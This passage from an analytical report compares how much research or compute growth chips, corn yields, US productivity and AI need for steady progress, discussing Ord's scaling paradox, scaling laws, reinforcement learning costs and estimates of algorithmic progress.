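But patents per researcher can rise while research productivity falls. Suppose 100 researchers produce 50 new patents a year in an economy with 1,000 patents in force. Later, 250 researchers produce 150 new patents a year in an economy with 4,000. Patents per researcher have risen from 0.5 to 0.6. But the stock of patents is growing by 3.75 percent a year instead of 5 percent, so growth per researcher has fallen by 70 percent.

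This happens whenever β is between 0 and 1. If patents are a good measure of ideas, Fort and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against a β above 1. They don't show that a fixed number of researchers could keep the stock growing at a constant percentage rate.

### How much of the finding survives

None of these critics disputes that growth has stayed level or slowed while research has grown several-fold. Fort and colleagues find the same pattern in their own data. They also estimate that companies' patents contributed a fairly steady amount to growth while research spending tripled. Even if regulation or weak competition explains why growth slowed, maintaining the contribution from patents took more and more research.

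The size of β, which determines how fast research has to keep growing, is much less certain. For the whole economy it is above 3 with the graduate wage and about 2.5 with the other two wage adjustments. If patents in force measure the stock of ideas, Growiec and colleagues' growth rates imply a β of only 0.5 to 0.7. With a β of 0.5, doubling the stock of ideas takes about 40 percent more research, whereas with a β of 3 it takes eight times as much.

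The claim that ideas themselves are getting harder to find is less well supported than the claim that growth takes more research. Some evidence for it doesn't depend on growth statistics. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) found that inventors are older when they first patent and that research teams have grown. He argues that people have to learn more before they can add anything new. But less able recruits, rivalry between companies and obstacles outside the laboratory could also raise the amount of research behind each percentage point of growth, and economy-wide figures can't separate these causes.

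The case studies are harder to dismiss, because transistor counts and crop yields don't depend on how statisticians measure TFP. Chips are the clearest example, because transistor counts grew steadily while the research behind them rose at least 8-fold, however it is measured. The economy-wide figures make it less likely that chips are an exception, but they are a poor guide to how much extra research any particular technology will need.

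## AI: the compute behind each gain in capability

Economists had to reconstruct the inputs behind chips and crops from old accounts, but AI developers can run experiments. They train the same kind of model many times, vary the training compute, and record how well each version does. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

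Training compute is a different kind of input from research effort, closer to the fertiliser on a field than to the breeders who develop the seed. But it is the input critics of AI usually have in mind, and it has grown much faster than research effort did in any of the older technologies.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord criticises how much compute AI progress requires, starting with OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 clearly better than GPT-3, but each took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-2 took 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. Ord says we would hope for a perceptible improvement in anything given 70 times the resources. If a method kept needing such increases, we would normally conclude that it was going badly.

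His next example is a chart that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first "reasoning" model. The chart shows o1's score on a difficult maths competition for American high school students rising in a straight line as compute increases. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Computer scientists associate such logarithmic returns with brute force, such as opening a combination lock by trying every number, where each extra digit multiplies the work by ten.

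Scaling laws are measured relations between a model's prediction error and its compute, data or size. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, called "loss", is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that was always certain and right would have an error of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on up to 23 billion tokens. When they divided compute in the best way between a larger model and more training, they found that

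error ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute. Ten times the compute lowers the error by only 11 percent. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million. The exponents for data and model size were a little better, at 0.095 and 0.076, so halving the error takes about 1,500 times the data or 9,000 times the parameters if nothing else is holding the model back.

Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of error, so halving the error doubles the accuracy. By this measure, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. He notes that computer scientists seldom see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable. In his view, more efficient training methods don't solve this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for every step without changing the ratio between one step and the next. He grants that progress over time has been impressive, and that the value of AI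 systems may grow much faster than technical measures of their quality.

### The floor under prediction error

No model can predict text perfectly, because what people write isn't fully predictable. One continuation is nearly certain after "the capital of France is", but thousands are reasonable after "she opened the door and saw". Kaplan and colleagues expected the error to flatten out before it reached zero, but they saw no sign of this in their data and left it out of their equation.

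Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it in:

error = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

- E is the floor, the error that an ideal predictor would still make.
- N is the number of parameters, and the second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and the third term is the penalty for limited training.
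- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their results.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of data takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Lu (2026) shows in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that with the best division between N and D, the error above the floor falls as compute to the power −κ, where κ = ab ÷ (a + b) and a and b are the scaling exponents for N and D. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents are around 0.3, which makes κ about 0.15. Halving the error above the floor then takes about 100 times the compute, compared with Ord's figure of a million times.

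Both figures can be true of the same models, for example, if the floor is 1.5 and each hundredfold increase in compute halves the error above it.

| Compute | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord says that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. In this example, the first millionfold increase roughly halves the total error, but it also cuts the avoidable error to an eighth. No amount of compute could halve the total error again, but the avoidable error would still halve with every hundredfold increase.

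The floor also accounts for the curved line that Hoffmann and colleagues got when they plotted error against compute on logarithmic axes. A power law with a floor looks straight on such a chart only after one subtracts the floor, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains. The curve therefore need not mean, as Ord concludes, that returns are even worse than a power law.

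I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 100, because researchers can't observe the floor directly. They infer it from the shape of the curve, and the exponent depends on their estimate. If the floor in the table were 1.6 instead of 1.5, the same total errors would imply an exponent of about 0.18. Lu's own charts use an exponent of 0.063, which means that halving the avoidable error takes about 60,000 times the compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* finds that the laws of 2020 and 2022 have similar slopes between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP and diverge mainly outside that range, so models trained within it provide little evidence about which law is right.

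The shape of the law isn't settled either. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, fitted the results of models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters using a floor plus two power laws. They also cite research on natural language in which uncertainty about the next token falls by about 8 percent each time the amount of preceding text doubles. So the floor depends on how much text the model can see.

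### What halving the error is worth

Measuring error from the floor makes the returns look better, but neither this nor Ord's measure of accuracy establishes how much a lower error is worth to anyone. In the 2020 results, a model reached an error of about 3 with roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, around a 500th of the compute used for GPT-2. GPT-4 used about 2 million times as much compute as that small model. If the 2020 law still held at GPT-4's scale, GPT-4's error would be about half as large, and by Ord's measure it would be only twice as accurate. This seems a strange way to describe the difference between a model much weaker than GPT-2 and one that could hold a conversation and write working computer code.

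The same improvement looks very different when measured in other ways. An error of 6 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 400, and an error of 3 means about 1 in 20. Halving the error took a millionfold increase in compute, and it raised this probability about 20-fold.

Small improvements can matter a great deal when a task has many steps. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake less than 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent of the time. This arithmetic is too simple, because real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but it shows how usefulness could improve quickly while a technical measure improves slowly. A measure could also improve more than usefulness does, for example if a model got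 better at predicting punctuation and common phrases, which make up much of ordinary text, but no better at reasoning.

The o1 chart has a different weakness. An exam score can't go above 100 percent, so the straight line has to be the middle of an S-shaped curve, as Ord says in a later essay. The line's slope depends partly on the exam. If all the questions were about equally hard, a modest increase in compute might take a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. If the questions varied widely in difficulty, the model's score would rise more slowly with compute.

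The comparison with brute force is therefore weaker than it sounds. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the problem's size, which they can measure in a definite way. Ord applies the same standard to the quality of an AI system, which has no agreed unit. If quality is measured in a different unit, the computation needed can grow polynomially with it, or even in proportion to it, as in the example of the rising test score.

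Each new GPT generation took about 70 times as much compute as the last, however the improvement is measured. With an exponent of 0.15, a 70-fold increase removes nearly half of the avoidable error, a respectable but expensive gain. Whether it is worth the money depends on what buyers do with it. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions one way the value could grow faster than the cost. If a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem and a $100 query couldn't, some customers would pay a thousand times more for the first.

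### Training compute since GPT-4

When Ord wrote his essay, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing about 4-fold a year. Its more recent estimate is about 5-fold. At the newer rate, a 70-fold increase takes a little over two and a half years.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the largest individual estimates it has published. That is about 25 times the training compute of GPT-4, which was released a little over two years earlier. Compute therefore grew about 4-fold a year between the two models, close to the older estimate of the growth rate.

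The trend is harder to follow after that. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 from six months earlier. That ended the sequence Ord used, in which each new version number meant about 70 times as much compute. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't disclose their training compute, and there are no good public estimates, so outsiders can't say how much compute the latest gains required.

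Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a smaller model can outperform a larger one trained with the same compute. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but trained on about four times as much text. It scored 67.6 percent on a broad exam of academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. Developers had been following the 2020 scaling law by putting most extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended dividing it about equally between model size and training data.

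Developers also depart from that recipe on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the recipe gives the lowest error for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with hundreds of millions of users may prefer to train a small model for much longer than the recipe suggests, because each answer will be cheaper to produce. Its training compute will look wasteful compared with the scaling law, even though the decision saves money.

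Epoch AI measures capability by combining the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. With training compute growing 5-fold a year, that comes to about 20 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. This figure compares two trends and does not isolate the effect of training compute, because better algorithms and other kinds of compute also contributed to the rise.

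Inputs have multiplied with each equal gain on the index, so returns are logarithmic by this measure too. But the index, like a chess rating and unlike a crop yield, has no true zero, so a model that scores 150 isn't 25 percent better than one that scores 120 in any useful sense. The steady rise is good evidence that progress has continued, but we can't reliably use it to judge whether each year's progress was worth more or less than the previous year's.

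### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Pre-training, which is training on ordinary text, used to account for nearly all the compute behind a new model. Since late 2024, developers have also used large amounts of compute in two other ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with answers that a computer can check, such as maths and programming exercises, and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other is having a finished model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more compute on each question.

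In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns to compute at the time of use and to reinforcement learning compute, starting from the o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in compute at the time of use raised the model's exam score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The reinforcement learning line is half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take a 10,000-fold increase in that compute. A later chart for o3, the next model in the series, is consistent with this: a 10,000-fold increase raised the score on another version of the exam from about 26 to 88 percent.

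He then estimates how much reinforcement learning compute would have to grow to match one of the old GPT-sized steps in pre-training, which he rounds to a 100-fold increase in compute. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times the training compute improves capability about as much as 1,000 times the compute at the time of use. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as compute at the time of use, or six instead of three, its compute would have to grow about a million-fold.

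The early gains were still cheap because companies had been spending so little on reinforcement learning. Suppose pre-training costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $1 million. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total from $101 million to $110 million, or about 9 percent. Another tenfold increase brings the total to $200 million, and the next brings it to $1.1 billion, 5.5 times as much. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, as in the $200 million case. Ord thought that its rivals weren't far behind and that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over.

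That would leave longer reasoning, which a company pays for with every answer. It pays for training only once and can spread that expense over all its users. If answers take 30 times as much computing, roughly the increase in one of Ord's examples, each costs the company 30 times as much.

In its reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning, but doubts that the cost will last. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability has been falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about 3-fold over those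 eight months. Epoch AI warns that some of the fall may be an artefact of testing, because small models that learn from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

Falling prices reduce the cost of last year's abilities, but Ord is concerned with the cost of going beyond them. Epoch AI's doubts about his estimate of reinforcement learning seem more important. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and each chart had only a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one published comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

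Doubling the slope would overturn Ord's conclusion, because it would halve the number of tenfold increases required. The 10,000-fold figure would become 100-fold, and the million-fold figure would become 1,000-fold, which is still very expensive but no longer absurd. These slopes came from unlabelled charts, and with logarithmic returns, a modest error in reading a slope produces an enormous error in the forecast.

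In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord forecast "a bit of slowdown" in 2026. He thought reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. The Epoch Capabilities Index had not clearly slowed by September 2026. Ord also argues that benchmarks have become less representative, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, and benchmarks are full of such tasks. The index is built from benchmarks, so it could keep rising steadily while progress on less checkable work slowed.

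A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To reason for longer than that, it has to work from a compressed summary of its earlier reasoning. Ord guesses that the returns to longer reasoning would then become somewhat worse, and that running many copies of a model in parallel might become a competitive way to spend the money.

### Lu's efficiency doublings

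If each gain takes many times more compute, developers can either spend more or get more compute from the same budget. Lu argues that continued progress depends on getting more from the same budget. He distinguishes the compute in a scaling law, an abstract amount of work, from the time and electricity needed to do that work. Better chips, less precise arithmetic and better software reduce the time and electricity without changing the law.

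The table shows how much of the avoidable error would remain after ten years if a developer used the same amount of electricity for training every year and its compute accumulated over time. The figures are calculated with Lu's formula for two values of the scaling exponent κ.

| Efficiency doubles | Total compute after ten years | Error left, κ = 0.15 | Error left, κ = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11 times | 70% | 86% |
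| Every two years | 90 times | 51% | 75% |
| Every year | 1,480 times | 33% | 63% |

Without efficiency gains, progress soon becomes very slow, because an eleventh year of the same spending adds less than a tenth to the total. If efficiency doubles regularly, the compute a developer can afford keeps multiplying, and a logarithmic relation then produces fairly steady gains. Lu compares this to Moore's law, though AI developers, unlike chipmakers, have had no agreed pace to aim for. He cites one estimate that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled every 16 months, and another that the price of running a model of fixed ability fell 280-fold in two years, but warns that these measure different things.

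Lu says that repeated doublings of efficiency are "required", which is true in the long run but doesn't describe the recent past well. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year, while training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Longer training runs and fuller use of each chip explain some of the difference, but higher spending must explain most of it. If performance per dollar were the only other factor, spending on the largest training runs would have more than tripled every year. Spending can't grow that fast for long, so if progress is to continue at the same pace, efficiency will eventually have to supply much more of the growth than it has so far.

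Those doublings also depend on decades of rising research effort in the chip industry. AI companies pay for that effort when they buy compute, but a count of their own researchers doesn't include it.

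## AI: the research effort behind better algorithms

AI companies' own efficiency gains come largely from better algorithms. A better algorithm gets more out of the same training compute, much as a better seed gets more out of the same fertiliser. Research on algorithms is therefore the part of AI most like plant breeding or chip design. It uses researchers and experiments to reduce the compute needed for the same performance.

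Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one method needs 400 units of compute to train a model that passes some test, and a later method needs 100, algorithms have improved 4-fold, or by two doublings. This measure has a true zero, like a crop yield but unlike an exam score, so economists can use it in the idea production function.

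Research on algorithms can also run into diminishing returns as the easy gains are used up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of one-time gains that AI researchers have already made. They removed duplicated text from their training data, and they corrected the balance between model size and training data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

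Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Epoch AI, seems to have been the first to apply Bloom and colleagues' approach to machine learning. His 2020 master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress in the field with the research effort behind it. Clancy discusses the thesis alongside Bloom and colleagues' cases in his newsletter on innovation, *What's New Under the Sun*.

### How fast algorithms improve

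Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues used data on more than 200 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance falls about 3-fold a year. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated about 6-fold, with a range from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no improvement, while a factor of 50 would cut the cost of a $50 million training run to $1 million in a year. The same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with the frontier.

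Part of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests one simple measure, the time it takes to train a model with the same prediction error as GPT-2. Better algorithms cut this time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

The catch-up estimate measures how much less compute a later developer needs to match a level that a leading model reached only recently. The compute needed can fall very steeply for reasons that have little to do with better ideas. The first company to reach a level may use more compute than necessary because it doesn't know in advance what will work. Its followers can also train small models on the larger model's outputs, which weren't available to the company that got there first. Catching up can therefore be very fast even when progress at the frontier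 is much slower.

Researchers also have to summarise many improvements in one number, and Erdil and colleagues describe two ways of doing it. One is to choose a test and a passing score, and track how much compute it takes to pass. The other is to fit a statistical model to many results and extract an average. They think neither is completely satisfactory. The compute needed to pass a narrow test can fall to a low level while the compute needed to pass a broader one hardly changes, and an average hides this difference.

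Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms for image recognition double effective compute every 9 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months. That range is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by between 1.4 and 8 each year. It includes an earlier estimate of 16 months by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the current era of AI.

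### Estimating r for a chess program

For software, Erdil and colleagues wanted a more reliable estimate of r, the returns to research effort, than dividing one growth rate by another would give. Real progress drifts upward with random fluctuations and occasional jumps, whereas the idea production function describes a smooth curve. They therefore added fluctuations and jumps to the equation, then looked for the values of λ and β that made the recorded history most probable.

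Their best data come from Stockfish, the chess program. They had 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024, and counted each gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which contributors test proposed changes.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing grew by 23 percent, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. The fuller model gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At an r of 0.83, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.3 times as much testing as the one before. Simple division can mislead when λ is small, and here λ is only 0.39, so doubling the number of tests run at one time speeds up progress by 31 percent. Stockfish's record also includes a large jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate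 positions.

An estimate of r can be trusted only if the research being counted drives progress. For Stockfish, testing seems to do so, though the evidence is tentative. A version of the model in which testing has no effect fits the data significantly worse. When Erdil and colleagues fitted both versions to the first 80 percent of the data, the version with testing gave the remaining 20 percent about 16 times the probability that the version without it did. But these results could mislead if contributors run more tests whenever improvements look promising, because testing would then rise along with progress without causing all of it.

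Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy failed the same check. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on TFP. Research and TFP had grown so closely together that the 66 observations provided only about three observations' worth of information for distinguishing λ from β. Most economists believe that research drives TFP, but they need other reasons for believing it. The problem is worse for AI, because its record is much shorter and nearly everything in it has grown at once.

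### Four fields with one observation each

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress over a whole period, which isn't enough to determine all the unknowns in the equation. So they used Bayesian estimation, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it to fit the data. Their starting range for r was 0.03 to 37.5. They measured research effort by counting everyone who had published on the subject according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

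| Field | Gain in efficiency | Research counted | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | 55% a year | Tests | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
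| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources. In reinforcement learning, the gain is that systems need fewer attempts to learn a task, which isn't quite the same as needing less compute. The interval for chess is approximate and was calculated from the standard error.

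An r of 1.44 means each doubling of efficiency in computer vision took about 62 percent more research than the last. For SAT solvers, each doubling took only 22 percent more. But every interval except the one for SAT solvers includes 1, and the one for linear programming ranges from steep diminishing returns to mild ones.

The intervals also assume that the data are right, and some of the data are very rough. SAT solvers are the one field whose interval is clearly above 1, but the evidence for them is some of the weakest. Their figure comes from a study that, according to its summary, found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues turned this into a doubling every two years by using the pace of Moore's law.

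The count of computer vision researchers includes only authors whose papers OpenAlex files under both computer vision and deep learning. Hardly anyone worked on both in 2012, and the figures imply that the number of authors almost doubled every year. A count of everyone working on computer vision would probably have grown more slowly and produced a higher r. The narrow count of corn research had the same weakness.

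### Estimates for recent AI

Tadepalli published a newer estimate in October 2026, comparing growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.3-fold a year. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Forecasters care a lot about whether the true value is above or below 1, because it affects whether AI systems that did the research themselves could keep speeding up progress.

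He also notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The next table uses his figure for the growth of research staff and shows what simple division would give for several rates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | r | Research for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.4 | 5.8 times |
| 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 times |
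| 6-fold | 2.1 | 1.4 times |
| 16-fold | 3.3 | 1.24 times |
| 60-fold | 4.8 | 1.15 times |

The last two rows use the catch-up estimates, which are the least suitable for this purpose because they include the benefits of copying. Without those rows, r still ranges from 0.4 to 2.1. A precise figure for research staff wouldn't help much while the rate of progress is this uncertain.

Every row gives a β above zero, so algorithms developed by human researchers alone need growing research effort to keep improving at a steady rate, as chips and crops do. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the historical studies of software and AI the same way.

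Another mismatch in Tadepalli's estimate is that his model concerns the compute needed to run AI systems, while most of the studies he draws on measure the compute needed to train them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that we don't know whether the returns to research are similar for the two. It recommends a measure that combines them, though nobody has worked out how much weight each should get.

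### Researchers and their experiments

AI researchers need compute to try out new algorithms, much as plant breeders need fields to try out new seeds. AI companies have been adding both researchers and compute, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed to better algorithms.

Suppose algorithms improve 3-fold a year while a company's research staff doubles and its compute for experiments quadruples. If only staff mattered, r would be about 1.6. If only compute mattered, it would be about 0.8. If the two mattered equally, research effort would be growing about 2.8-fold a year and r would be just under 1.1. The same history fits all three cases, and as long as staff and compute keep rising together, more years of data will do little to show which is right.

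The figures for the five software fields measure research input inconsistently. The chess figure counts tests but not programmers, while the other four count authors but not their computers. The table therefore doesn't show that chess programmers face worse returns than computer vision researchers.

Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort avoids this problem because it includes equipment, but AI companies don't publish the accounts needed to calculate it. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and how fast their algorithms are improving internally. The researchers count these among the biggest unknowns in the field.

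Compute for experiments has probably grown faster than research staff, since even the compute in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. If so, estimates of r that count only people are too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also concludes that existing estimates are too high, because they all come from a period of rapid growth in compute. Some of the gains attributed to software may have come from compute, or may have been possible only because compute was growing.

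Measuring research input by counting people may cause only a modest error if researchers can manage without large experiments. They might learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, find ways to run experiments with less compute, or work on ideas that need no experiments. If these substitutes work well, compute contributed less to past progress than its growth suggests. Nobody has tested this directly by holding a company's compute constant for a few years and seeing what its researchers achieved.

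### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson's Forethought post *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token. In his example, the design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

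Suppose a company discovers the design while its training runs are small, then scales them up. It will eventually measure a 4-fold gain in efficiency. Its researchers made only one discovery, and the extra compute increased its benefit. If we credit the whole gain to research, we will overestimate what the same researchers could have achieved with a fixed amount of compute.

Davidson thinks the effect on r is probably small because of how he guesses companies measure progress. In another invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. To match the newer model, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company records a gain of about 3.3 times.

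To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount it used in 2025. If the older algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Using this gain lowers r by about a quarter for the same growth in research effort. The correction is fairly small because compute only tripled between the two measurements.

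Invented numbers can illustrate the bias but not measure its size, and Davidson asks companies to publish the real ones. His argument also applies only to measurements made at short intervals. Many public estimates compare models from very different years, and training compute grew more than 100,000-fold between GPT-2 and Grok 4. Over such a gap, the growth in compute can inflate the value of an old idea far more.

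A small target can have the opposite effect, because an algorithm that helps only very large models contributes nothing to the 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models, as we would expect if some gains depend on scale. But the GPT-2 figure also comes to about 2.5-fold a year, even though GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so the estimates don't consistently rise with scale.

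### Counting ideas in research papers

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, try to count ideas directly. They use 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treat every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea becomes "stable" when at least 10 papers use it in one year and at least 10 in the next. It counts as dead after three years without being stable, but it can become active again. The active ideas in any year are those that have ever been stable, minus the dead ones.

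They divide the history into three cycles, separated by AlexNet in 2012 and by the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. For each cycle, they fit the number of active ideas with an S-shaped curve that rises towards a ceiling. Exhaustion means the number later drops below this curve. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the later drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. The number has also begun to bend downward since large language models took off in 2022, although Lu and colleagues say this period is too short for a definite claim.

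The proposed explanation is that a big success draws researchers away from everything else. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to more than 55 percent in 2025. Of about 919,000 moves researchers made between subfields, 54 percent were into AI. Attention to keywords also became more unequal. Its Gini coefficient, which is zero when all keywords are equally common, rose from 0.26 to 0.33. If the next breakthrough has to combine ideas from outside the current approach, a field that converges too completely may have fewer of them to work with.

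Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology, first with a new kind of electron microscopy and then with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The microscopy came from academic research, so corporate research agendas can't fully explain such cycles.

The evidence that exhaustion is getting steeper is weak. Each curve has six adjustable numbers, and the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly observations, so the curve could fit almost any path. Lu and colleagues describe the drops as modest or severe and show them in a chart, but don't give the fitted rates of decline in their text.

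Nouns are also a poor guide to how useful an idea is. "Mixture" and "expert" were common words long before anyone built a language model around a mixture of experts. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they counted phrases, but a phrase that appears in ten papers could name a method that halves the cost of training or one that achieves nothing. Methods that companies keep secret don't appear in the count.

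The study has no data on AI performance, research spending or compute, so it can't show that research productivity has fallen. Algorithms kept improving through much of the period when the study finds severe exhaustion, as the falling cost of matching GPT-2 shows. Researchers who crowd into one approach may even improve it faster. If Lu and colleagues are right about the danger, the harm would come later, when the current approach stops improving and researchers need a different one.

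## Is AI's need for rising inputs unusual?

Nearly every technology in the earlier sections needed more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate, so AI isn't unusual in needing growing inputs, but it could be unusual in how much they have to grow. The diminishing-returns parameter β allows a direct comparison, because the input has to grow by a factor of 2^β each time the output doubles.

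### The cases side by side

The values in the last column of the table were calculated for this report and are not published results. For chips, the economy and corn, each value is 2 to the power of the β that Bloom and colleagues report in their working paper. For AI, each value comes from the growth rates in the row or from the scaling laws for prediction error. A growth figure of × 1.07 means growth of 7 percent a year. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50 percent success rate.

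| Output | Input | Input growth per year | Output growth per year | Input for each doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Research effort | × 1.07 | × 1.4 | 1.15 times |
| TFP of the US economy | Research effort | × 1.04 | × 1.015 | about 10 times |
| Corn yield | Research on seeds and crop protection | × 1.04 | × 1.014 | about 20 times |
| Corn yield | Research on seeds only | × 1.08 | × 1.014 | about 150 times |
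| Efficiency of AI algorithms | Research staff | × 2.3 | × 2.5 | 1.9 times |
| AI time horizon | Training compute | × 5 | × 8 | 1.7 times |
| AI time horizon | Effective compute | × 15 | × 8 | 2.5 times |
| AI accuracy (1 ÷ avoidable error) | Training compute | × 5 | × 1.3 | about 100 times |
| AI accuracy (1 ÷ total error) | Training compute | × 5 | × 1.08 | about 1 million times |

For corn and the whole economy, the last column is higher than the two growth columns suggest because growth slowed while research expanded, and β reflects how much research would have been needed to keep growth constant. By the same calculation, soybeans and wheat need between 13 and 110 times as much research for each doubling of yield, depending on the crop and how research is counted.

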